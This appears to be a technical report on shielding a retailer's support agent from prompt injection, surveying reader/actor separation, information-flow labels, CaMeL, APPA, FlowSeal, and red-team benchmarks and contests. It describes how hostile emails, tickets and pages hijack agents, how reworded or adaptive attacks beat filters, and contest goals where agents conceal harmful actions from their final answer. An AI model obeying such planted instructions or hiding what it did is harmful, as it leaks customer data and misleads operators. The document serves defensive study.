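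Some of these exceptions will be predictable. For example, a gift recipient may ask when the gift will arrive, although the order belongs to the buyer. Giving the agent access to all orders would let it answer, but would also bring back the confused deputy problem. The retailer could instead put a long random code in the gift notice and add a tool that accepts the code and returns only the delivery date. A hijacked agent could not use this tool to find the buyer's name, address or other orders.

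## Design analysis: keeping outside text from choosing the actions

Narrow tools limit what a hijacked agent can do, but an attacker's text can still choose which tools it uses and when. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for deciding when an agent can safely work alone. It considers three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
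- C: the agent can change something or communicate with the outside.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. A new session starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation".

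The rule draws on Willison's trifecta, but property C is broader than his third capability because it includes changing data, so it covers a fraudulent refund that leaks nothing. The retailer's agent has all three properties on almost every ticket, because it reads a stranger's email, opens an order and sends a reply. If employees spent one minute approving each of the 10,000 daily replies, the work would take about 167 hours, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Each person would approve nearly 500 replies a day. Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail because someone confirms an action without looking.

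One of Meta's examples is a public-facing travel assistant with properties A and B. The designer restricts C by having a person confirm every booking or payment. A support desk cannot rely on the customer's confirmation, since the customer may be the attacker.

The retailer can instead divide the work. Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the switch breaks the path from hostile input through private data to an outgoing action. For example, an agent could browse the web without private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally when it gains access to internal systems. A support agent has to reply after opening the order, so the retailer has to divide the work differently, with separate models for reading and acting.

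### A reader model and an actor model

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a system with three components. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, carries out the tool calls and passes data between the models.

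For the retailer, the quarantined model is a reader and the privileged model is an actor. They could handle the late parcel like this:

1. Code establishes the verified customer and gives the email to the reader.
2. The reader returns two fields, a request type from a fixed list and an order number or "none".
3. Code rejects any other output. It checks that the order belongs to the verified customer and replaces its number with a label such as A.
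4. The actor receives "late parcel, order A" and looks up the order and the policy. It never receives the email.
5. Code fetches the carrier's page and gives it to a second reader, which returns a status from a fixed list and a date.
6. The actor chooses the late-parcel template, and code fills in the date and sends the reply.

An email that completely controls the reader can only make it return a wrong value from the permitted set. The email cannot add a recipient or a tool call.

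Some text, such as a new delivery address, does not fit on a list. In Willison's design, the controller stores such text under a name like `$VAR1`. The privileged model never receives the text, but it can direct the controller to use `$VAR1` in a tool call.

Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It makes the software more complex and the assistant less pleasant to use. A single mistake that passes outside text to the privileged model also undoes the protection. He also assumed that the user is trustworthy, which a support desk cannot assume.

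### Six patterns and a furniture shop

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can be reliably safe. They recommend agents that can do less. Once an agent has read untrusted input, the system should make it impossible for that input to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to approach this:

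| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model translates a request into an action from a fixed list and receives no results | Select the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, or the plan itself if the text is in the user's request |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
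| Dual model | One model reads and another acts, as in Willison's proposal | Falsify the values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message after choosing the action | Influence the action, but not the wording of the answer |

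One of their case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. They consider its internal documents a low risk as long as the search excludes product reviews. The main risk is the user's own message. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting in hostile text that makes the chatbot leak the customer's data through a link or image. A user might also get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

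The first design uses a classifier that refuses messages unrelated to furniture. It accepts or refuses each message as a whole, so an attacker may get a hostile request past it by including a furniture question in the same message. A stricter design uses the action selector, which compares the message with a list of expected requests, using numerical representations of their meaning, and carries out a listed request only if the match is close enough. This blocks honest requests that the developers did not foresee. An attacker can still word a message to match the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to carry out.

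If a model has to summarise or format the result, context minimisation protects that step by giving the model a cleaned-up version of the request and the result, without the customer's original message. At the retailer, this would stop a customer from getting an answer in rhyme by asking for one. Replies would also be less personal, since details such as the late parcel being a birthday present would not reach the model.

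### Testing the division in OpenClaw

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) of the security company Trend Micro tested how much a divided system helps. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents. They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages.

After removing duplicates, they had 22,899 attacks that had worked in the original challenge. A single agent running GPT-5-mini resisted 97.2% of them without any added defence. The 649 attacks that succeeded became the test set for three other designs:

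| Design | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent, no defence | 649 of 649 | 100% |
| One agent that first writes a structured summary | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor, with a free-form summary | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor, with a structured summary | 0 of 649 | 0% |

The reader's only tool stored a summary. The actor could send email but received only the summary. Separating the tools therefore accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, and the further drop from two to none could be chance.

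The structured summary still had free-text fields for the email body and any action items. In the full design, injected content reached the summary in 63.7% of cases. A program checked the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but it only recorded matches without blocking them. The attacks still failed, and Cheng and Tsao think this was because the summary had removed the persuasive framing.

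The comparison probably overstates the effectiveness of every defence somewhat, because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had succeeded once against the single agent, and some of these might have failed on a second attempt without any defence. Zero successes in 649 attempts could still mean a true success rate of up to about 0.5% for attacks of this kind. The experiment did not include adaptive attacks written to survive summarising, which could succeed more often. It also did not measure whether the divided system still completed useful work.

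### Passing text between agents

Pylon, which sells support software, divides its product differently. According to Zhao (2026), in *The agent that talks can't look. The agent that looks can't talk*, its Support Agent replies to customers without human review but cannot read past tickets or internal notes. The Background Agent can read them and draft a reply, but a person must approve the draft before it is sent. In tools that Pylon built, the system sets the account and the contact's address, and the agent cannot see or change them.

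These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and Zhao gives no test results. Zhao does acknowledge the design's drawbacks, though. The Support Agent can't read old tickets, so Pylon builds it a knowledge base from 90 days of resolved tickets, after removing personal and account-specific details. Customers wrote part of those tickets, and removing personal details does not remove false statements or hidden instructions, so staff still need to approve each article.

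Zhao explains that Pylon could have skipped the human review and let the Background Agent send the Support Agent a summary. Pylon decided against this because the summary would reconnect private data, hostile text and outgoing messages, and could hide an attack from anyone checking the records. ConductorOne, whose agents approve or deny access requests, does let its privileged agent work from a sanitised, structured summary of the request, which code or a quarantined agent produces.

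The OpenClaw result supports Pylon's concern about summaries, since most of the injections got into them. Passing fixed values is safer than passing a summary because code can check each value against a list. The retailer can pass fixed values from its reader to its actor without having a person approve every reply.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents show how a division between agents can fail when they are free to ask each other for help. AppOmni described the problem in November 2025, before it published the BodySnatcher flaw. Three default settings made it possible: the underlying model supported agent discovery, the system grouped agents on the same channel into one team, and each agent was visible to its teammates. If an agent could not complete a task, a coordinating program looked for a teammate that could.

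Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to put hostile instructions in a ticket's description. An administrator then asked an agent that categorises tickets to process it. That agent could not carry out the instructions, so the system brought in a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello gained an administrator role and sent data out by email.

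The agents ran with the administrator's permissions because the administrator had started the task, so this was also a confused deputy problem. ServiceNow confirmed that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported in early 2026 that the feature was still on by default. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello attributed the behaviour to the default settings rather than to a bug in the AI.

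Costello told AdExchanger that human approval was the only fix. His article also recommends placing agents in separate teams, each limited to one task, which would reduce the damage without requiring approval for every action. AppOmni sells a monitoring product for these agents, but both measures are changes to ServiceNow's settings. An agent that categorises tickets only needs to return a category. If code accepted only a category from it, the hostile ticket could not have reached the second agent this way.

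### Labels for writers and permitted readers

Splitting the models does not show which data may go into a particular email or web request. Information-flow labels can. Each piece of data has a label (*W*, *R*), where *W* is the set of people who could have written or influenced it and *R* is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

**(*W₁* ∪ *W₂*, *R₁* ∩ *R₂*)**

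Anyone who could have written either piece counts as a possible writer of the result, but only people allowed to read both pieces may read it. Combining data therefore never removes a possible writer or adds a permitted reader.

Each tool call also has two sets. *A* contains the people whose influence the tool accepts, and *D* contains everyone outside the system who will receive data from the call. The policy layer allows the call only if

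***W* ⊆ *A* and *D* ⊆ *R***

The late-parcel ticket might use these labels, where "carrier" includes anyone who can place text on its site:

| Data | *W*: could have written it | *R*: may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Customer | Customer, retailer |
| Items in the order | Retailer | Customer, retailer |
| Tracking number | Retailer | Customer, retailer, carrier |
| Late-delivery policy | Retailer | Everyone |
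| Tracking page | Carrier | Customer, retailer, carrier |

Suppose one model handles the whole ticket, and its label covers everything in its context. After the model reads the email and the order, only the customer and the retailer remain in *R*. The next step, `fetch_page`, sends data to the carrier. The carrier is not in *R*, so the policy layer blocks the request, even though the carrier already has the tracking number.

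Labelling each value separately solves this. Code takes the tracking number directly from the order, and the number keeps its own label, which lets the carrier read it, so the request can go ahead. Other order details in the same web address would fail the test, because the carrier may not read them.

The reply combines the order, the policy and the carrier's date. Its *W* contains the retailer and the carrier, both of which `send_reply` accepts, and its *R* includes the customer, so the email can go out. If a faulty search had added the internal fraud manual to the context, only the retailer would remain in *R*, and the policy layer would block the reply. Code cannot determine which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the reply would be blocked even if the model had not used the manual.

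As in Conflux, the test would block a refund on the fifth day if the actor had already read the tracking page. To avoid this, the system has to decide on the refund before the actor reads the page, or keep the page out of the actor's context.

The labels do not show whether a statement is true, so a false delivery date from the carrier passes the test for `send_reply` just as a correct one would.

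### CaMeL and FIDES

Even with separate models, hostile text can change the data in an otherwise correct tool call by the privileged model. For example, a quarantined model asked to find an address in an email could return the attacker's address instead. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) extends Willison's design to protect against this.

In CaMeL, the privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program. For the late parcel, it might be:

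```
order = get_order("A")
page = fetch_page("A")
date = quarantined_model("Find the delivery date", page)
send_reply(late_parcel_template(order, date))
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The tracking page can change the value of `date`, but it cannot add a line that issues a refund. If the program chooses between two branches, outside data can affect which one runs but cannot create a third. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

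CaMeL protects the data as well. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that every value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, much like the labels above. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the arguments and these records, then allows or denies the call. The guarantee holds only if the request is trustworthy and the policies and interpreter are correct. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks.

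The protection can fail when one CaMeL agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction, which the first two agents treated as data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

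Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is not very reassuring, because the purpose-built attack shows that the gap can be exploited. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models. The agents ran without data policies, so the results cover only which actions they took.

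FIDES (2025) also labels data by who may read it and how far to trust it. Code checks these labels before each tool call, according to *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026). FIDES can keep untrusted text out of the planning model's context by storing it in a variable. A quarantined model can then answer questions about that text. The protection depends on correct labels and on rules that cover the harmful action. For example, a rule about who may read data will not stop a second refund to the right customer.

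### APPA: recovering from a blocked action

Strict labels can prevent an agent from finishing its work. Reading more data never widens the set of permitted readers or makes the context more trustworthy, so an agent that reads one hostile page may lose its most useful tools for the rest of the session. APPA tries to solve this without weakening the checks.

An APPA label contains a set of permitted readers and a trust level. Combining two labels keeps the readers they share and the lower trust level. Before a tool runs, APPA works out what the label would be after the call and checks that label. If it checked only the data the agent already had, a tool that reads and sends in one step could email a confidential record before the label reflected that the record had been read. APPA checks again, using the actual result, before that result enters the model's context.

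When APPA blocks a call, it lists the permitted ways forward. A missing earlier step may have to happen first. A manager or another approver can permit that exact call once. An approved program can remove confidential details. The agent can also read the untrusted material in a branch, a temporary copy of the session whose text does not return to the main one.

The branch returns only the fields that the main agent specified before it opened the page. These can be yes-or-no answers, numbers within a range, or items from a fixed list, but not free text. In one example, a support agent uses a branch to read a public issue tracker and gets back a ticket number, a severity and a component name. Hostile text can still make the branch return a value that is correctly formatted but false, so Kravchenko and colleagues leave it to each company to decide whether to trust such a value.

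APPA guarantees that a hijacked model cannot send data to an unauthorised recipient unless an approver permits it within limits set in advance. This guarantee assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate and the checking code works.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office workflows, with three models and five repetitions. In half of the runs, they encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in documents. With APPA, the three models completed 88.0%, 89.5% and 90.0% of their 200 tasks, and no attack succeeded in any of the 600 runs. With the controls open, agents completed 90.0 to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0 to 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

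Most of APPA's usefulness came from its two ways to recover, suggested remedies and branches. With one model, removing the remedies reduced task completion to 35.0%, and removing the branches reduced it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case. On a second benchmark, based on OWASP's list of risks for agents, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded.

Two FIDES configurations completed only 36 to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and 26 to 35% of attacks succeeded. These results don't show that FIDES is a weak design, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote both configurations and left out rules that the benchmark needed, such as exact recipients and limits on repeated actions. The tests also covered only 20 different workflows, repeated many times, so a new kind of task could expose a gap.

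### FlowSeal: when the person asking is the attacker

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies a threat closer to customer support. The attacker is the person sending the agent requests, who seeks private information about somebody else and disguises the request as ordinary work. One attack asks the agent to clean up a list of true and false facts about a person. The agent deletes the false ones, which shows the attacker that the remaining entries are true.

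The FlowSeal defence labels private records with their owners and tracks which ones the agent has read. Whenever the agent tries to send or share something, code checks the destination. It allows trusted recipients and blocks known bad ones. For an unknown recipient, a separate language model compares the proposed message with the private records and returns "safe" or "blocked". The agent cannot skip this step, no matter how the attacker describes the request.

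With a conventional defence, which put the rules for identity and consent in the model's instructions, the list-cleaning attack exposed 75.6% of the private items, compared with 2.3% under FlowSeal. Another attack, which asked the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, exposed 52.2% under the conventional defence and 0.5% under FlowSeal. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. With its code check switched off, it completed 81.2%, but the shared-document attack exposed 28.4% of the private items.

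FlowSeal can also block legitimate disclosures. When the owner of the data was willing to consent, it completed only 32.7% of the disclosures, while the other defences completed between 61% and 86%. Many disclosures never happened because the agent asked for consent less often. The retailer could avoid much of this by marking the verified customer as a trusted recipient for their own records, since most tickets need no one else's data.

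The guarantee holds only if the checking model makes no mistake. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study because they consider newer models better at resisting it. A retailer has to consider it, because a customer's email can contain both a disguised request and an injected instruction. The draft reply might then carry hostile text to the checking model too. FlowSeal would suit the retailer best as a second check on data that the narrow tools have already limited to one customer.

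Kravchenko and colleagues, who implemented FIDES policies in Microsoft's agent framework, report that code controls the tool calls. This contradicts another claim by Shim and colleagues, that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model. Shim and colleagues did not run FIDES, so the account by Kravchenko and colleagues is more credible.

The table gives the results for all four systems, but the tests differ too much to rank them:

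| System and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attack success or items leaked without it | Attack success or items leaked with it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | No figure | Comparable | No figure | Nearly zero |
| FIDES, two configurations, Bench-Corp | 90.0–92.5% | 36–46% | 30.0–39.5% | 26–35% |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 90.0–92.5% | 87–91% | 30.0–39.5% | 0% |
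| FlowSeal, harmless tasks and shared-document attack | 81.2% | 72.4% | 28.4% | 0.5% |

### When the request comes from an outsider

CaMeL writes its program from the user's request. This is reasonable for a personal email assistant because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, its owner has nothing to gain by attacking it. In customer support, the request is the customer's email. If the privileged model wrote a program from a hostile email, CaMeL would carry out the attacker's plan. The data policies might block some of the calls, but control-flow integrity would give no protection.

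APPA depends less on the request, because neither the customer nor the model can approve a blocked action. Someone at the retailer still has to define which actions need approval, and a false claim that fits the rules will pass.

The retailer can solve part of the problem by having staff write the programs in advance, so that the customer's email only selects one of them. Suppose the menu has five entries: late parcel, damaged item, return, policy question and other. If the customer has three recent orders, the reader picks one menu entry and either one of the orders or none, so the actor can receive only 5 × 4 = 20 inputs. Staff can test all 20 and check that each is safe for the verified customer, whatever the email said. They couldn't do this for free text, because a field of 200 letters and spaces has about 10²⁸⁶ possible values.

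The fixed menu prevents outside text from adding new actions, but code still has to check the action that the reader selects. If a hostile line in a forwarded message makes the reader select "damaged item", the program for damaged items must apply the refund limits and check the order's history. A dishonest customer can get the same selection without hijacking the reader, because reporting a broken item is a normal use of the menu. The limits on refunds and accounts therefore have to restrict the losses from false claims.

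Many honest emails will not fit the menu. The retailer could send these to a separate agent that reads the email and public support documents and writes a free-form answer. This agent has properties A and C of Meta's rule but not B, because it has no access to orders or refunds. A hostile email could still make it write something false or embarrassing, and the controls on outgoing messages would still apply. If the answer depends on an order, the agent passes the ticket to staff.

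Free-text fields can easily return as developers add features. A developer might add a summary of the customer's complaint to help the actor choose a better reply. The actor would once again be reading words that an attacker can influence, as in OpenClaw. If the reply depends on whether a parcel is a gift, a yes-or-no field is enough.

A new delivery address has to be free text, but the actor does not need to read it. The actor only needs to start a procedure in which code stores the address as a variable, checks it against a postal database, and sends it to the customer's existing contact for confirmation. The address lines on a carrier's label may still have room for a hostile sentence, so any later model that reads the address must treat it as external content.

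If the reader writes the query for `search_docs`, a hostile email can also influence which support documents the actor receives. The email cannot change the documents' contents, and the search code still excludes documents the customer may not read. Choosing the query from a fixed list would remove this influence, but the list would not cover questions that staff had not expected.

The note that `escalate` sends to staff is also free text, because an employee usually needs the customer's own words. The screen can show those words in a separate box marked as the customer's message. If the employee asks an AI assistant to handle the ticket, the assistant will read the same words while holding the employee's permissions, just as the ServiceNow agents held the administrator's permissions. The assistant therefore needs the same separation between reading and acting, and access only to the data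 of the customer who sent the ticket.

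## Controlled experiments: how often models and filters are fooled

Narrow tools and fixed menus limit the damage when the model obeys a hostile email. Other defences try to stop the model from obeying it, by helping the model notice the attack or by adding a second model to look for it. In experiments, attack success rates against these defences range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from differences in how hard the attacker tries and what the experimenters count as one trial.

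### How AgentDojo tests an agent

A prompt injection test gives an agent a task and plants an instruction in something the agent will read. It then measures whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent still completed its task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind several results in earlier sections, runs such tests in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking settings. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague whose email address is on her website. One attacker goal in the same setting is to make the agent send someone a phishing link.

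AgentDojo pairs each task with each attacker goal in the same setting. Its first version had 629 cases: 40 tasks × 6 goals for office work, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 cases.

After each run, ordinary code checks what changed in the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a strong attack might hijack it too. They report three figures: the share of tasks the agent completes with no attack present, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. The first two are necessary because an agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when a user openly asks for it. If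 it can't, a failed attack may only show that the agent lacks the skill.

In 2024, the best agents completed fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks, and attacks succeeded against them in fewer than 25% of cases. AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which are worded the same way whatever the defence, are now a weak test of the leading models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025.

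These attacks still work on many other models a retailer might choose. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's cases on 13 models, with the planted text in the output of a tool the attacker controlled. The attack success rate averaged 37.5%, with 54.9% for GPT-4.1 and 8.8% for the newer Gemini 3 Flash.

Sakib and colleagues then moved the same text into the tool's description, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. The rate fell to 6.8% for GPT-4.1 and rose to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking reversed in 35 of the 78 pairs of models, so a company that chose its model from the first test alone could have picked the weaker one for its own system. The retailer writes its own tool descriptions, so an outsider can use this route only if the retailer installs another company's tools.

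### Defences that depend on recognising an attack

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the model's instructions, for example to ignore any commands on web pages. A variant called prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model returns to its task. Spotlighting marks the text in the prompt to help the model tell trusted passages from untrusted ones. Such tags had no effect on their own in the *Silent Egress* test.

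Developers can also train a model to prioritize the operator's instructions by showing it many examples of planted commands and adjusting it until it ignores them. The aim is an instruction hierarchy, in which the model puts the operator's instructions above the user's and does not treat text from tools as instructions to follow.

Filter models run outside the agent and check incoming text or the agent's output. Most are much smaller than the agent's own model, so running them on every message takes little compute.

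Other defences detect attacks using something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text, since the second run did not include the user's request.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences. Most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which relied on fixed attacks or on general search methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which an attacker develops against the particular defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

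The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first calculates from the model's internal values which changes to a text would make the attack more likely to succeed. The second trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The third has a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people devised attacks, competing for $20,000 in prizes.

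| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wording and marking of the prompt | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% | 95–99% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0–28% | 71–94% |
| Traps | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero | Data Sentinel bypassed every time, MELON up to 95% |

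The rates come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers guard mainly against jailbreaking, so they matter less to the retailer. The filter figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 95% rate for MELON is for an attacker who knew how MELON worked, but the search reached 76% without that knowledge.

For the defences tested on AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues also compared models. They gave the search up to 800 attempts per case and counted a case as broken if any attempt worked:

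| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: cases broken | GPT-5 Mini: cases broken | Gemini 2.5 Pro: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |

AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the search succeeded against the same model in three cases out of four. A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

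Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt defences added no robustness. The Gemini 2.5 Pro results support this, but Spotlighting may have helped GPT-5 Mini, where the share of cases with a successful attack fell from 75% to 47%. The size of any benefit is uncertain because the attack search ran only once per case and results varied a lot between runs.

PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard stopped few attacks, though it had little effect on ordinary work. Many successful attacks were hard to filter because they looked like routine business notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages.

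Human contestants did better than the automated search. At least one contestant broke each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favours the contestants because it sets the combined efforts of many people against one run of the search. The best single contestant among those who tried all 29 broke 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attack would have failed in most of the chosen cases. Those designs also suit fewer tasks, so a fair test would need cases where the right action depends on what the agent reads.

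### Newer models and stronger attackers

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested newer ones, including four versions of Gemini and several models whose developers publish the weights. Their attacker was a group of AI agents that worked in parallel and shared what they learned.

The 100 test scenarios gave the attacker harmless goals. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a health reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test only whether the model treats planted text as an instruction. If the goal were harmful, a model may accept the instruction but still refuse to act on it because it recognises the harm.

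The strongest attackers could reliably make every model tested follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust in public tests. The models resisted less as the attacking model became more capable. Kurakin and colleagues describe the resistance of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, three recent models with published weights, as "remarkably low". They tested Gemini without the extra protections Google places around it, so the results don't measure how often Google's products are fooled.

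Attacks with harmless goals resemble the retailer's situation because refunds are routine for a support agent and nothing about the call itself looks dangerous. A model that would refuse to email a password may still issue a refund if a web page contains an instruction to do so.

### Rewording one request

An attacker may not need a swarm of agents. *The Framing Gap* compared ten openly worded types of attack with eight versions of one of them. The secret and the attacker's goal stayed the same, but most of the eight versions presented leaking the secret as a routine technical step.

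| Model | Openly worded attacks | Reworded family |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and four are small open models, so the rates are weak evidence about a leading model in late 2026. The effect of wording is more likely to last. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of one version that had worked every time on GPT-4o, and the success rates of the five ranged from 0 to 100%. A paraphrase picked at random worked 52% of the time. The chance that at least one worked was 82% with two paraphrases and 96% with three.

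Finding the first working version was harder. Thirteen texts that the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 trials. So an attacker who obtains one working text can vary it with little effort, but someone starting from nothing may need many attempts or an automated search.

The same experiment tested SecAlign, a training defence, on a small tool-using agent. SecAlign blocked all 20 trials of a standard attack, which the untrained model followed every time, but the reworded attacks still succeeded in 32.5% of trials. A separate filter flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones, but its instructions described this kind of attack, and nobody tried to write a page to evade it.

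### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people competing for money made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The retailer faces both indirect and direct attacks, and when participants tried to breach confidentiality, 29.8% of indirect attacks and 7.8% of direct ones succeeded.

The organisers then replayed a selection of attacks. The models broke between 20% and 60% of the rules under test when each attack was tried once, and most models broke close to 100% when each was tried ten times.

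Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a later contest on indirect injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attempt had to cause a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer.

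Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly steady rate throughout the contest, even against the strongest model. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

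Gray Swan has repeated the contest in 2026, with rounds up to August. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, also describes a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. The report calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind so far, though Reflection is one of the sponsors.

### What developers report

Replayed attacks from Gray Swan's contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Google DeepMind figures that Kurakin and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test it includes. It also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it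 uses in production. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model is trained to refuse them, but it gives no overall rate.

Gray Swan's tracker compares attack success rates across developers. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 2.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Claude models close behind, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3% across 15 attacks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A retailer that switches to a cheaper open model may therefore lose most of the protection that training provides.

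### Why the rates differ so much

The low rates and the high ones can both be correct, because they often answer different questions:

| Test | What counts as one trial | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Gray Swan's contest, Claude Opus 4.5 | One attempt | 0.5% |
| The same contest and model | One scenario, after everyone's attempts | 35.1% |
| Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini | One case, with a fixed attack | 0% |
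| The same cases and model | One case, with up to 800 adaptive attempts | 75% |

The rate per attempt measures how often a casual attacker succeeds. When one success is enough, the rate per scenario matters more to the retailer because it measures whether a determined attacker eventually succeeds.

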